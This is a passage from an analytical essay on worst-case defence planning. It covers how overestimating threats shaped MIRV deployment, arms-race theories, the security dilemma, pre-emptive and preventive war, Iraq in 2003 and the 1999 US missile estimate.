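The Soviet Union followed in 1975 and 1978, and added about 1,000 warheads a year in the late 1970s. Those warheads, and overestimates of their accuracy, led to fear of a "window of vulnerability". According to Podvig, the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s was meant to restore the balance. The United States had multiplied its warheads to overwhelm a Soviet defence that hardly existed, and ten years later it was spending money to protect itself against the same technology.

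### What the estimate caused and what would have happened anyway

Engineers and officers wanted MIRVs for reasons unrelated to Tallinn. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study of the American decisions, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, telling Congress that the idea arose because planners in 1961 and 1962 had more targets than Minuteman missiles to aim at them. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also testified that Congress was funding the work before anyone knew about the Moscow defence.

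Foster and Laird were defending the programme when the Soviet defences that had justified it were looking much smaller than expected, so they had a reason to stress its other uses. Laird's point about dates is also weaker than it sounds, because officials were already preparing for a Soviet missile defence before the satellite passed over Tallinn. The radars had worried analysts since 1960, and in November 1963, eight months before the satellite pass, the Pentagon told the Navy to design a new submarine missile that could better penetrate defended cities.

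McNamara used MIRVs to show that an American missile defence, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted and he opposed, could not work against a determined attacker. They also let him refuse the Chiefs' requests for more launchers, since the existing missiles could now cover more targets.

The Tallinn discovery seems to have changed military opinion of MIRVs. Until 1964, Manteuffel writes, many officers disliked them because they looked like a way to save money by cutting the number of missiles. A country that needed 200 warheads could put them on 20 missiles instead of 200, but an enemy could destroy 20 missiles far more easily. The prospect of a large Soviet defence gave the United States a reason to keep all 200 missiles and fit them with 2,000 warheads, which would cost more.

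The estimate probably affected how soon and in what numbers MIRVs appeared more than whether they appeared. The programme's later history supports this. According to *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, an internal memorandum, a Colonel Wood was arguing by May 1969 that existing and planned American forces would overwhelm a far larger Soviet defence than the agencies then expected. The United States still deployed MIRVs the next year, and it kept them after a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited missile defences and so removed the original justification.

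Verifying a ban would not have been the main obstacle. According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), an official advisory committee told the Nixon administration that it could monitor a ban on flight tests without inspectors on Soviet soil. The blog attributes the administration's refusal of a ban to a wish for freedom of action. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the decision a "MIRV mistake" by President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, who made it after the intelligence had improved.

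Nitze recalled that the Soviet Union had tested an earlier system, Griffon, against both aircraft and missiles, and he believed the Soviets dropped the antimissile role because MIRVs would have defeated the system. If so, the forecast proved too high partly because the United States had acted on it by developing MIRVs, which would partly excuse the error. But Manteuffel thinks Soviet leaders left the Moscow system half built because they could see it was futile, and the United States had well over 1,000 long-range missiles by 1966, before it had deployed any MIRVs. The forecast could therefore have proved too high even without MIRVs.

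### Wohlstetter's case against the spiral

This account is a version of the action-reaction thesis, which holds that each side arms mainly in response to the other. McNamara reasoned this way when he advised President Johnson on a limited American missile defence. McNamara counted fewer deaths from a Soviet attack as a benefit only if the Soviets did not react immediately.

Wohlstetter objected that the thesis leaves out money. A 1958 study had described a scenario in which the Soviet Union built 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, and the West answered with half a million. At the prices of the time, those would have cost more than the annual output of the United States. Governments also want schools, roads and low taxes, so they would stop building long before that point.

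Richardson's drag terms already allow for some of this, but they grow only in proportion to a side's own force, whereas a real budget can stop growing abruptly. If neither side in the simple model could afford more than 150 units, both would stop at 150 instead of 182. Such a cap prevents a runaway spiral but not waste, because each side would still own 50 more units than it would without padding.

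Wohlstetter also argued that overestimating a threat can discourage a response. One of his examples was McNamara's refusal to build a heavy missile defence that the Soviet Union could offset. Low estimates, by contrast, could encourage spending. In the early 1950s, Americans planned huge defences against bombers because they assumed that intercontinental missiles would not matter until the late 1960s.

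With this kind of discouragement, each side in the model wants a smaller force when its rival looks stronger, because the contest seems less worthwhile. Suppose each side wants 160 minus 0.6 times its count of the rival's force. Without padding, the two sides still settle at 100. If both pad their counts by 30 per cent, they settle at about 90, whereas the same overestimate nearly doubled the forces in the earlier example.

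His strongest evidence is the spending figures. In constant 1974 dollars, the American budget for strategic forces exceeded $19 billion in each of three peak years between 1956 and 1961, then fell by about 8 per cent a year from 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive energy of the American stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. He thought new technology often let the Pentagon replace weapons instead of adding to them. Soviet strategic spending rose steadily, roughly in line with the Soviet economy, while American spending climbed, levelled off and fell.

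The spending totals refute the idea of an exponential race, at least for the United States up to 1974. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that overestimates made forces larger than they would otherwise have been. Spending peaked from 1956 to 1961, the years of the bomber and missile gaps, and fell during the decade when American forecasts of Soviet launchers were too low. Wohlstetter attributed the rise to the Korean War and growing distrust of Soviet aims, and the decline to a better understanding of what nuclear weapons could not do. His explanation and the milder claim both fit the dates, so we cannot decide between them from the spending totals alone.

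Budgets are also an imperfect measure of what a rival sees. The number of American offensive strategic warheads grew by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, even as spending fell. Wohlstetter thought counting warheads was misleading because their average yield had fallen by more than three-quarters. But a Soviet planner trying to protect missile silos or airfields had to worry about how many separate targets the Americans could hit.

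### The later critics

The most detailed recent attack on the thesis is *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne accept that the United States and the Soviet Union influenced each other. They reject the claim that American programmes were the main motive for Soviet ones, and the conclusion usually drawn from it, that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. They found no evidence that restraint by one side led to restraint by the other.

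Many of the former officials interviewed cited Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Most of them had run or defended American nuclear programmes, so their agreement is weak evidence. But Brown's remark describes a real pattern that a reaction model has to account for.

In the model, a side that is behind can keep building while its rival cuts. Suppose the Soviet force is 40, the American force is 100, and each side aims for 40 plus 0.6 times the other's force. The Soviet target is then 100. If the United States cuts its force to 80, the Soviet target falls to 88, which is still more than twice the Soviet force, so the Soviet Union keeps building, though it intends to stop sooner. Brown's pattern counts against the model only once the Soviet Union had caught up, and whether it had depends on the measure. It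 passed the United States in intercontinental missile launchers in 1969 and in all long-range missiles and bombers in 1973, but it never caught up in warheads.

The critics' best evidence is a 1995 study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. It concluded that the size of the Soviet build-up came mainly from the needs of the Soviet defence industry, whose managers wanted stable, continuous production. Factories that must stay busy will keep making missiles whatever the other side does, so in Richardson's terms the constant is large and the reaction is small.

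The same study found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in quality. MIRVs were such an advance, so this finding supports the most important link in the Tallinn story. In an official history of the competition completed in 1981, Ernest May, John Steinbruner, Thomas Wolfe and Alfred Goldberg found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and warned against sweeping generalisations. They were equally firm in rejecting inexorable Soviet designs and action-reaction cycles as explanations.

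### Where the two accounts make different predictions

Both sides of this debate can explain why two hostile states own many weapons, but they disagree about what should happen when one state changes course or learns that it was wrong.

| Question | If reactions to the rival drive the build-up | If budgets, industry and politics at home do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a programme shrink when the feared threat fades? | Yes | Not usually | The United States deployed MIRVs after most analysts had stopped fearing the Tallinn system |
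| Does one side's pause slow the other? | Yes | No | The American launcher total levelled off in 1967, and Soviet launchers kept rising |
| Do the two budgets rise and fall together? | Yes | Only by chance | American strategic spending fell after 1961 while Soviet spending rose |
| Does one side copy or counter the other's new weapons? | Yes, after a delay | Only if it suits its own industry | Soviet MIRVs arrived five years after American ones |

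The pause in launchers is a poor test because the United States never really paused its buildup. Garthoff points out that it stopped adding launchers because MIRVs were a more effective way to stay ahead. It had added 1,060 missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 between 1968 and 1972. The similar totals suggest that Moscow was catching up, although Soviet factories working at a steady pace might have produced about as many. State Department analysts favored the first explanation in 1976, arguing that the Soviet Union was building vigorously to avoid falling behind in quality.

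Missile defence is a better example of mutual restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits in 1972 and tightened them in 1974 to one site each with no more than 100 launchers. Critics can fairly reply that these limits were negotiated, and that a unilateral American halt might have achieved nothing.

American spending fell and no force grew without limit, so the runaway version of the spiral is wrong. A weaker version still holds for particular weapons, where one side's new technology prompts the other to copy it and bad estimates speed up the exchange. A planner also can't be sure how strongly a rival will react, which affects how much he must build to keep a safety margin. To stay 38 units ahead of a rival that adds 0.1 units for each unit he adds, he must add about 42 units. If the rival adds 0.6 units for each of his, he must add 95.

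A planner who cannot tell which figure is right has one more reason to choose hedges that he can stop if the threat fades. In the memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, on strategic forces for the fiscal years 1967 to 1971, the Pentagon kept decoys and similar aids in development so that the United States could deploy them if the Soviet Union built its defences. MIRVs also began as insurance, but testing them made them much harder to give up. The physicist Richard Garwin recalled in *The Origin of MIRV* that American officials hardly considered abandoning MIRVs in 1972, arguing that the Soviet Union would never accept a ban on a weapon that only the United States had tested.

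## How preparing for the worst can bring on a war

A rival who sees a larger force may enlarge his own, put his missiles and bombers on alert, or attack first. The planner knows that the extra weapons are a precaution, but the rival can't tell this from the weapons themselves, because most weapons that can repel an attack can also help to launch one.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the standard account of this problem, the American political scientist Robert Jervis compared a state with a person afraid of crime. That person can bar the windows or move to a safer neighbourhood, and only criminals have reason to be alarmed. States seldom have such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

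At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States wanted to limit Japan's heavy cruiser fleet to 60 per cent of the size of its own, while Japan wanted 70 per cent. The Japanese spokesman argued that the ten-point difference made an American attack possible, and that by insisting on it the Americans seemed to want to keep that possibility. An American planner could have seen the same difference as a safety margin. In January 1939 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, reasoned about Germany as the Japanese spokesman had about the United States. He asked Mussolini why Germany wanted more weapons when nobody could successfully attack it any longer. Chamberlain had good reason to worry, but Jervis warns that such inferences are often wrong, because governments underestimate how threatening they look to others.

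Jervis added that leaders who do not understand the security dilemma see extra weapons as a low-risk precaution and treat a rival's objections as evidence of guilt. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the new NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He said any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections would look like evidence of guilt whether the Soviet Union was frightened or aggressive.

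### When a margin is most dangerous

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether observers can tell forces built for attack from forces built for defence.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
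|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Every state's precautions threaten its neighbours, and each has reason to strike first | Precautions cause some alarm, but states can usually feel safe at the same time |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but aggression may succeed | Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

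A safety margin works most like household insurance in the bottom right of the table and least like it in the top left. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, mainly because its leaders had seen Bismarck win quick, easy victories and expected the next war to follow the same pattern. Each army thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an enormous advantage. Jervis wrote that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. At sea, everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal guns could do, and the navies began the war by preparing to defend themselves.

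It is difficult to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. Egypt could not have crossed the Suez Canal in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. With nuclear weapons, the usual meanings of offense and defense are almost reversed. A system that protects cities is threatening, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can attack. Missiles that can hit only cities are fairly reassuring, because their main use is to retaliate. Jervis warned that the most dangerous situation could return if both sides came to rely on land-based missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs).

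Scholars still dispute how harmful an advantage for the attacker is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and then whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is much easier than attack, because a small force is then enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, welfare first falls and then rises, so an intermediate balance can be worse for states than a strong advantage for the attacker.

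### Striking first out of fear

A pre-emptive attack is one that a government launches because it thinks its rival is about to attack. Suppose that the government would lose nothing if peace held, 100 if it were attacked first, and 60 if it struck first. If p is the chance that the rival is about to attack, the government's average loss from waiting is 100p, so it should strike only if p is above 60 per cent. If striking first gave a larger advantage and reduced the loss to 20, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

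A planner who uses the maximin rule ignores p. He strikes because the worst result of striking is a loss of 60, while the worst result of waiting is a loss of 100. Assuming the worst about a rival's forces leads to a larger budget, but assuming the worst about its intentions leads to an attack in any crisis where striking first is better than being struck. McNamara could assume the worst about Soviet intentions without concluding that the United States should attack, because American forces could survive a surprise attack. Waiting was therefore little worse than striking first.

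Soviet leaders may have felt less secure in the early 1980s. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called RYAN, under which they ordered officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in ministries or drives for blood donors. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that his colleagues sent home alarming details they did not believe. A later American review described a KGB computer model that scored Soviet strength at about 45 in 1984, with American strength set at 100. Soviet analysts regarded a score of 60 as safe.

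From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held an exercise called Able Archer, which rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising American readiness in return.

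Historians disagree about how close this came to war. A 1984 Special National Intelligence Estimate judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but in 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on a "hair trigger". Nate Jones, who collected many of the declassified documents, takes the danger seriously. Simon Miles, using records from former Warsaw Pact countries, argues that Soviet leaders never expected an attack that November. There is good evidence for a limited Soviet alert, but no document made public so far shows Soviet leaders considering a first strike. If they had been, matching their alert would have been the most dangerous American response.

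### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis had earlier contrasted two general explanations of such conflicts. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression, so threats make matters worse and reassurance can help. In the deterrence model, one state wants to gain at the other's expense and watches for signs of weakness, so concessions invite further demands and strength keeps the peace.

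People often cite 1914 as the example of a spiral and the 1930s as the example of failed deterrence. The two are connected, because the British overapplied the lesson of 1914. According to Jervis, their views about the causes of the First World War predisposed them to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but it "helped destroy Europe". A planner who worries about spirals can therefore make an error as serious as any caused by worst-case planning.

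A rival's build-up does not show which model applies, because frightened and aggressive states would both respond to new weapons by building their own. Even Jervis changed his view of the leading case, the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his shock on realising that Jervis had concluded that the security dilemma did not cause it. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist known for his work on trust between states, has also built a formal version of the deterrence view. In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, he argues that races arise when two states have a real conflict of interest and at least one may be unable to bear the strain of more military spending. If so, arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed.

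A planner who cannot tell which kind of rival he faces should build his safety margin from forces that suit either kind, such as submarines whose missiles cannot destroy the rival's silos.

### How a small suspicion can spread

Two governments may both arm even if both would prefer not to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two states that must decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each prefers that neither builds it, but would rather build than be the only one without it. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. A few governments have such low costs that they would build whatever the other did.

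Suppose being the only one without the weapon costs 100, being the only one with it brings a gain of 5, and the cost of building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Governments with a cost below 5 always build. They are about 6 per cent of the total.
2. Each government therefore expects at least a 6 per cent chance that its rival will build. That makes building worthwhile for any government with a cost below about 11, which is 14 per cent of them.
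3. The chance is now at least 14 per cent, so governments with a cost below about 18 build too, which is 22 per cent.
4. Continuing the same reasoning raises the share to 33, 45, 60, 78 and 98 per cent, and finally to all of them.

Both governments therefore build, although each knew from the start that the other was probably peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström proved that with costs spread like this, any share of governments that always build, however small, leads to the same result.

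The process can stop if governments with low costs are rare. Suppose instead that the share with a cost below c is (c/80)², and that the gain from being alone with the weapon is large enough for 5 per cent of governments to build regardless of what their rivals do. The process then stops when about 12 per cent of them build. If the gain is a little larger, so that 7 per cent would build regardless, the process continues until they all build. An intelligence agency that slightly exaggerates the number of hostile governments may therefore cause a much larger change in behaviour.

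Talking can help prevent an arms race even when nobody can enforce a promise, which is surprising because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound friendly. Baliga and Sjöström found a pattern of behaviour in which the friendliest and the most aggressive governments both send a friendly message, while those in between send a tough one because they mainly want to know what the rival will do. If both messages are tough, neither side builds. If one is tough and the other friendly, both sides build. If both are friendly, only the aggressive governments build. Because the in-between governments don't send friendly messages, the chain of suspicion breaks, and if aggressive governments are rare enough, the chance of an arms race is close to zero.

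But some governments that appear friendly are still deceivers. Baliga and Sjöström point to the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler made a promise he did not intend to keep, to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one. They also note that their result does not apply where striking first brings a large advantage, since a government may then attack a rival it believes to be peaceful.

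### Showing that one wants only security

A state can make its peaceful intentions more believable by taking a step that an aggressor would find too costly. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, which Kydd published in 1997, showed that a build-up can rationally make others more afraid, even if nobody is biased, and asked when a state seeking only security could hold back to calm those fears. His later work treats reassurance as a process with two rounds, in which a government can cooperate or not in each. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain it with these payoffs:

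| Outcome | Peaceful government | Hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It alone refuses to cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It alone cooperates | −1 | −1 |

The first round has smaller stakes than the second. For example, the first might limit one type of missile and the second might limit all of them. The first round's stakes are a fraction *a* of the second's, and the chance that the other government is peaceful is *t*. A hostile government that pretends to be peaceful gives up *a* in the first round, whatever the other side does. In return, it can exploit a peaceful rival in the second round, which is worth 2*t* on average. If *a* is more than 2*t*, the hostile government does better by not pretending.

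A peaceful government that cooperates in the first round gains a if its rival is peaceful and loses a if the rival is hostile. It also expects to gain 2t from cooperation in the second round, where t is the chance that the rival is peaceful. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if a, the importance of the first step relative to the second, is less than 2t/(1 − 2t). If the chance that the rival is peaceful is 20 per cent, the first step should be between 40 and 67 per cent as important as the second. If the chance is 10 per cent, it should be between 20 and 25 per cent as important. A suitable first step exists however little the two sides trust each other, but the range narrows as trust falls.

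Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model of reassurance with volunteers in a laboratory. Steps of intermediate size worked best, as the model predicts, but the volunteers cooperated much less than it predicts. Even after the most convincing signals, they remained quite uncertain about each other. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation, although in theory a smaller first step should have solved that problem. Volunteers playing for small stakes are a poor substitute for a government, but leaders also have trouble recognising reassurance.

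In 2013 the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo examined more than 30,000 documents on how American and British leaders judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. The evidence fitted her theory that leaders choose which signals to heed based on their expectations, and that hawkish leaders often dismiss reassurance as a trick even when it involves real sacrifice. Intelligence agencies judge intentions more by the rival's weapons, which they know best. A state that wants to calm its rival's intelligence agencies should therefore cut weapons they can count. Its leaders may also need to meet the rival's leaders in person, because such meetings strongly influence leaders.

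### Attacking before the rival's weapon is ready

States start preventive wars because they fear a rival's future strength, not an imminent attack. Overestimating the rival's present strength discourages such a war by making it look harder to win, but overestimating its future strength makes the war look more urgent.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 15 in the fighting, so war now is worth 35 to each. For one of them, peace is worth 50 if its rival never gets a new weapon but only 20 if it does. If q is the chance that the rival gets the weapon, peace is worth 50 − 30q on average, and war is better if q is above 50 per cent. If the true chance is 30 per cent but cautious analysts report 60 per cent, the government starts a war that leaves it worse off. If the weapon would reduce the value of peace only to 40, peace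 would be better than war at any probability.

This simple example leaves out bargaining. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) built a model in which the two sides can make each other offers, but the rival cannot promise not to exploit a new weapon once it has one. They found that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting, and when governments expect war later anyway. An alarming forecast of war can therefore help to bring one about. Because governments act on expected shifts, a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or hold back when one is coming.

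The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a private note about dropping one on Stalin, but he did nothing to stop the Soviet programme, which tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe argue that this was partly because the United States expected the Soviet Union to need much longer. If so, underestimating the Soviet programme may have helped to prevent a war. Some historians instead emphasise that the United States was unprepared for war or had moral objections to starting one.

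In later work, Bas and Coe modelled a state that can see only part of its rival's nuclear programme. Unless the two sides reach a deal, the state watches the programme and attacks once the weapon seems nearly ready. Its estimate of the time remaining therefore predicts when it will attack, and a wrong estimate can produce a "mistaken" preventive war. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence is consistent with the model. An estimate that the weapon is close can also lead to a settlement, since they found that deals are most likely when a programme is either rudimentary or apparently near success.

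### Iraq, from 1991 to 2003

After the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors found that Iraq had a much larger secret nuclear programme than American intelligence agencies had known. Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium, including one the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. The discovery made analysts determined not to underestimate Iraq again. After inspectors left in 1998, new evidence became scarce.

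The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Analysts often attributed the lack of evidence to concealment, as Team B had done with Soviet systems for detecting submarines. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, made the error easier by remaining ambiguous about whether he had such weapons, partly to deter Iran.

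Weapons inspections gave the United States a way to reduce its uncertainty about Iraq without going to war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March. An American-led search afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no organised effort to restart the nuclear programme.

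The war killed about 4,500 American service members and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States over $800 billion. An overestimate can therefore lead to the kind of disaster that planners usually associate with underestimates. But the written estimate was probably not the main cause of the war. American officers had been revising invasion plans since late 2001, and Vice President Dick Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons, more than a month before the agencies finished their estimate. The estimate had more influence on Congress, which authorised the use of force that October. Many of the officials who wanted war had other reasons, including a wish to remove Saddam, and some might have wanted it even with an accurate estimate, though they would have had much more trouble persuading others.

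### Do arms races lead to war?

Single cases cannot show how often build-ups end in fighting, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many disputes. In the best-known study, published in 1979, Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965 and checked whether an arms race had preceded each one. Paul Diehl repeated the study in 1983 with different rules.

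| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

The results differ so much mainly because the two men counted differently. Wallace treated each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate case, so a few huge wars accounted for many of his 26. He also multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so a very fast build-up by one side could count as a race. Diehl combined the related pairs and counted a race only when both sides increased their spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years.

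Michael Horn proposed another measure in 1987, based on whether each state's military spending was growing faster than its long-term average and accelerating. Susan Sample compared the measures in 1997 and found that disputes during a mutual build-up were more likely to lead to war, though the effect was smaller than Wallace had claimed. She also considered wars that broke out within five years of a dispute. This matters for cases such as the Agadir crisis of 1911, which ended peacefully three years before France and Germany went to war. She found a much weaker link after 1945, when nuclear weapons made war between great powers far more dangerous.

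Even a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so a build-up may result from a quarrel that would have led to war anyway. The deterrence model also predicts wars after arms races, because an aggressor arms before attacking and its victim tries to catch up. To separate these explanations, researchers would need cases in which a state armed for reasons unrelated to its rival, such as keeping its factories busy, but they have found few. The studies also begin with disputes, so they leave out arms races that never produced one. And because they measure build-ups on both sides, they are poorly suited to wars like the 2003 Iraq War, in which the United States attacked a much weaker state over weapons that Iraq was not building.

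## Wasted effort and needless retreat

Surplus military strength can hurt a country even if no rival reacts to it, because money, engineers and years spent preparing for an imagined threat are not available for a real one. The claim that excess costs "only money" omits this opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up. A householder who buys too much fire insurance may only have to take a cheaper holiday, but a defence ministry with a fixed budget that prepares too well for one attack has to prepare less well for another.

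### Two threats and one budget

Suppose one rival threatens a country with missiles and another with submarines. The strength of each threat follows the earlier curve, with a most likely value of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, and each unit of shortfall causes damage of 10. This time parliament has fixed the total at 200 units, so the best plan is 100 against each.

If the analysts mistakenly report that the most likely missile threat is 138, a planner who believes them will shift 19 units from submarines to missiles, so that he is equally likely to fall short against either threat. Another planner might hear the correct figure of 100 but apply the 9-to-1 margin to the missiles first, because voters fear them more. He buys 138 units against missiles and has 62 left for submarines.

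| Plan against missiles | Plan against submarines | Average shortfall, missiles | Average shortfall, submarines | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 12 | 12 | 239 |
| 119 | 81 | 5 | 24 | 286 |
| 138 | 62 | 1 | 39 | 409 |

In the last row, the final unit bought against missiles prevents only about 1 of damage on average, because there is a 10 per cent chance of needing it. The same money spent on submarines would have prevented about 9. The 9-to-1 ratio misled the planner because it included the price of a surplus unit but not the damage caused by lacking a unit elsewhere.

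If parliament would pay for 276 units, he could buy 138 against each threat, and a surplus would again cost only money. Parliaments often find extra money after a scare, so the real situation lies somewhere between the two cases. Extra engineers and test ranges are harder to find quickly.

Buying the wrong kind of force can be as wasteful as buying too much of the right kind. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues in *The Pentagon Needs To Rethink Its Worst-Case Scenarios Against China And Russia* that planning for an invasion of Taiwan favours ships and aircraft that are too expensive to buy in large numbers and poorly suited to a long blockade. He disputes the common Pentagon assumption that forces able to defeat such an invasion can also handle smaller contests. He suggested that the limited war then under way in eastern Ukraine might be a better guide for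 planners than a scenario of Russian tanks crossing Latvia. But Russian tanks drove towards Kyiv in 2022, so planners who drop the worst case to save money for likelier ones are also taking a risk.

### The missile estimate of 1999

In 1995 the American intelligence agencies judged that no country beyond the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada within 15 years. The Federation of American Scientists observed that this gave little support to people who wanted a national missile defence soon. In July 1998 a commission appointed by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld, a former Defense Secretary, reported that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The Independent noted that the commission reached a more alarming conclusion partly because it considered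 the worst case rather than the likely one. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. The third stage failed, but American analysts had not known it existed.

The agencies' next estimate was much closer to the commission's view. Its published summary, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), looked ahead to 2015. The agencies had previously dated a threat from when a country deployed a missile. They now dated it from the first flight test, because a country could use a single tested missile to make threats. They acknowledged that this made their dates a few years earlier. They also gave prominence to what countries "could" build, and noted that some of their own analysts thought this put too much weight on implausible developments.

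| Country | Forecast of an intercontinental missile threat by 2015 | What it had by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | "Most likely" | A large rocket that first flew in 2006 and put a satellite into orbit in 2012, but no intercontinental missile test |
| Iran | "Probably" | Rockets that had launched small satellites, but no intercontinental missile test |
| Iraq | "Possibly" | Nothing |

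The summary wording concealed wide disagreement. Some analysts thought an Iranian test before 2015 very likely, while others gave it less than an even chance. On Iraq, the most sceptical analysts thought a test unlikely. The least alarmed view was correct for both countries.

The estimate also drew attention away from a larger change. Russia then had about 1,000 long-range missiles carrying 4,500 warheads, and the agencies expected that force to shrink dramatically. Thielmann (2003) pointed out in *Rumsfeld Reprise* that the opening pages did not make plain that the total missile threat to the United States would fall by thousands of warheads, though a careful reader could work this out. Thielmann was not a neutral judge, because he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency to dissent in public, but the bureau's forecast was better than the estimate's. It told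 the Senate in 2001 that only North Korea could threaten American territory with new missiles in that decade, and only if it resumed long-range tests.

A 2015 study compared the estimate with later events and found it too pessimistic and partly political. Its author concluded that such worst-case thinking contributed to a rushed testing programme, premature deployment of missile defences at home and an oversized system in Europe.

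Government audits support the first two charges. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin deploying interceptors in 2004. To meet the deadline, the Missile Defense Agency designed, tested and built the system at the same time. *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the system's performance as still "uncertain and unverified" because the agency had not completed a realistic test from start to finish. A 2006 report in the same series found that poor quality control had left the performance of some interceptors in doubt. Engineers later discovered a design fault in a newer version that was already in production. By 2012, GAO reported, the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that version had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

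The Missile Defense Agency expected to spend about $21.8 billion on the system between 1997 and 2009, according to GAO's *Missile Defense*. Thielmann argues that some of this money would otherwise have gone to defences against shorter-range missiles, which already threatened American troops abroad. The 1999 estimate itself had described that threat as immediate. If he is right, the case closely matches the two-threat example, although he does not say how much money was diverted.

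The estimate was only one cause of the rush, and the commission's report and the North Korean launch probably did more to create the sense of urgency. In July 1999, weeks before the agencies finished the estimate, President Clinton signed a law that committed the country to a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. In 2000, after receiving the estimate, he still postponed the decision to deploy.

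Defenders of the programme start with the reassuring estimate of 1995. Spadilliero (2026) argues that the 1998 launch proved how unprepared the United States was after it. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, and a second test in November suggested that it could reach the whole United States. The agencies' 16-year forecast was therefore only about two years early. According to The Washington Times (2025), the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, built solely to counter North Korean missiles. It would have had none in 2017 if it had waited for the July test before starting work.

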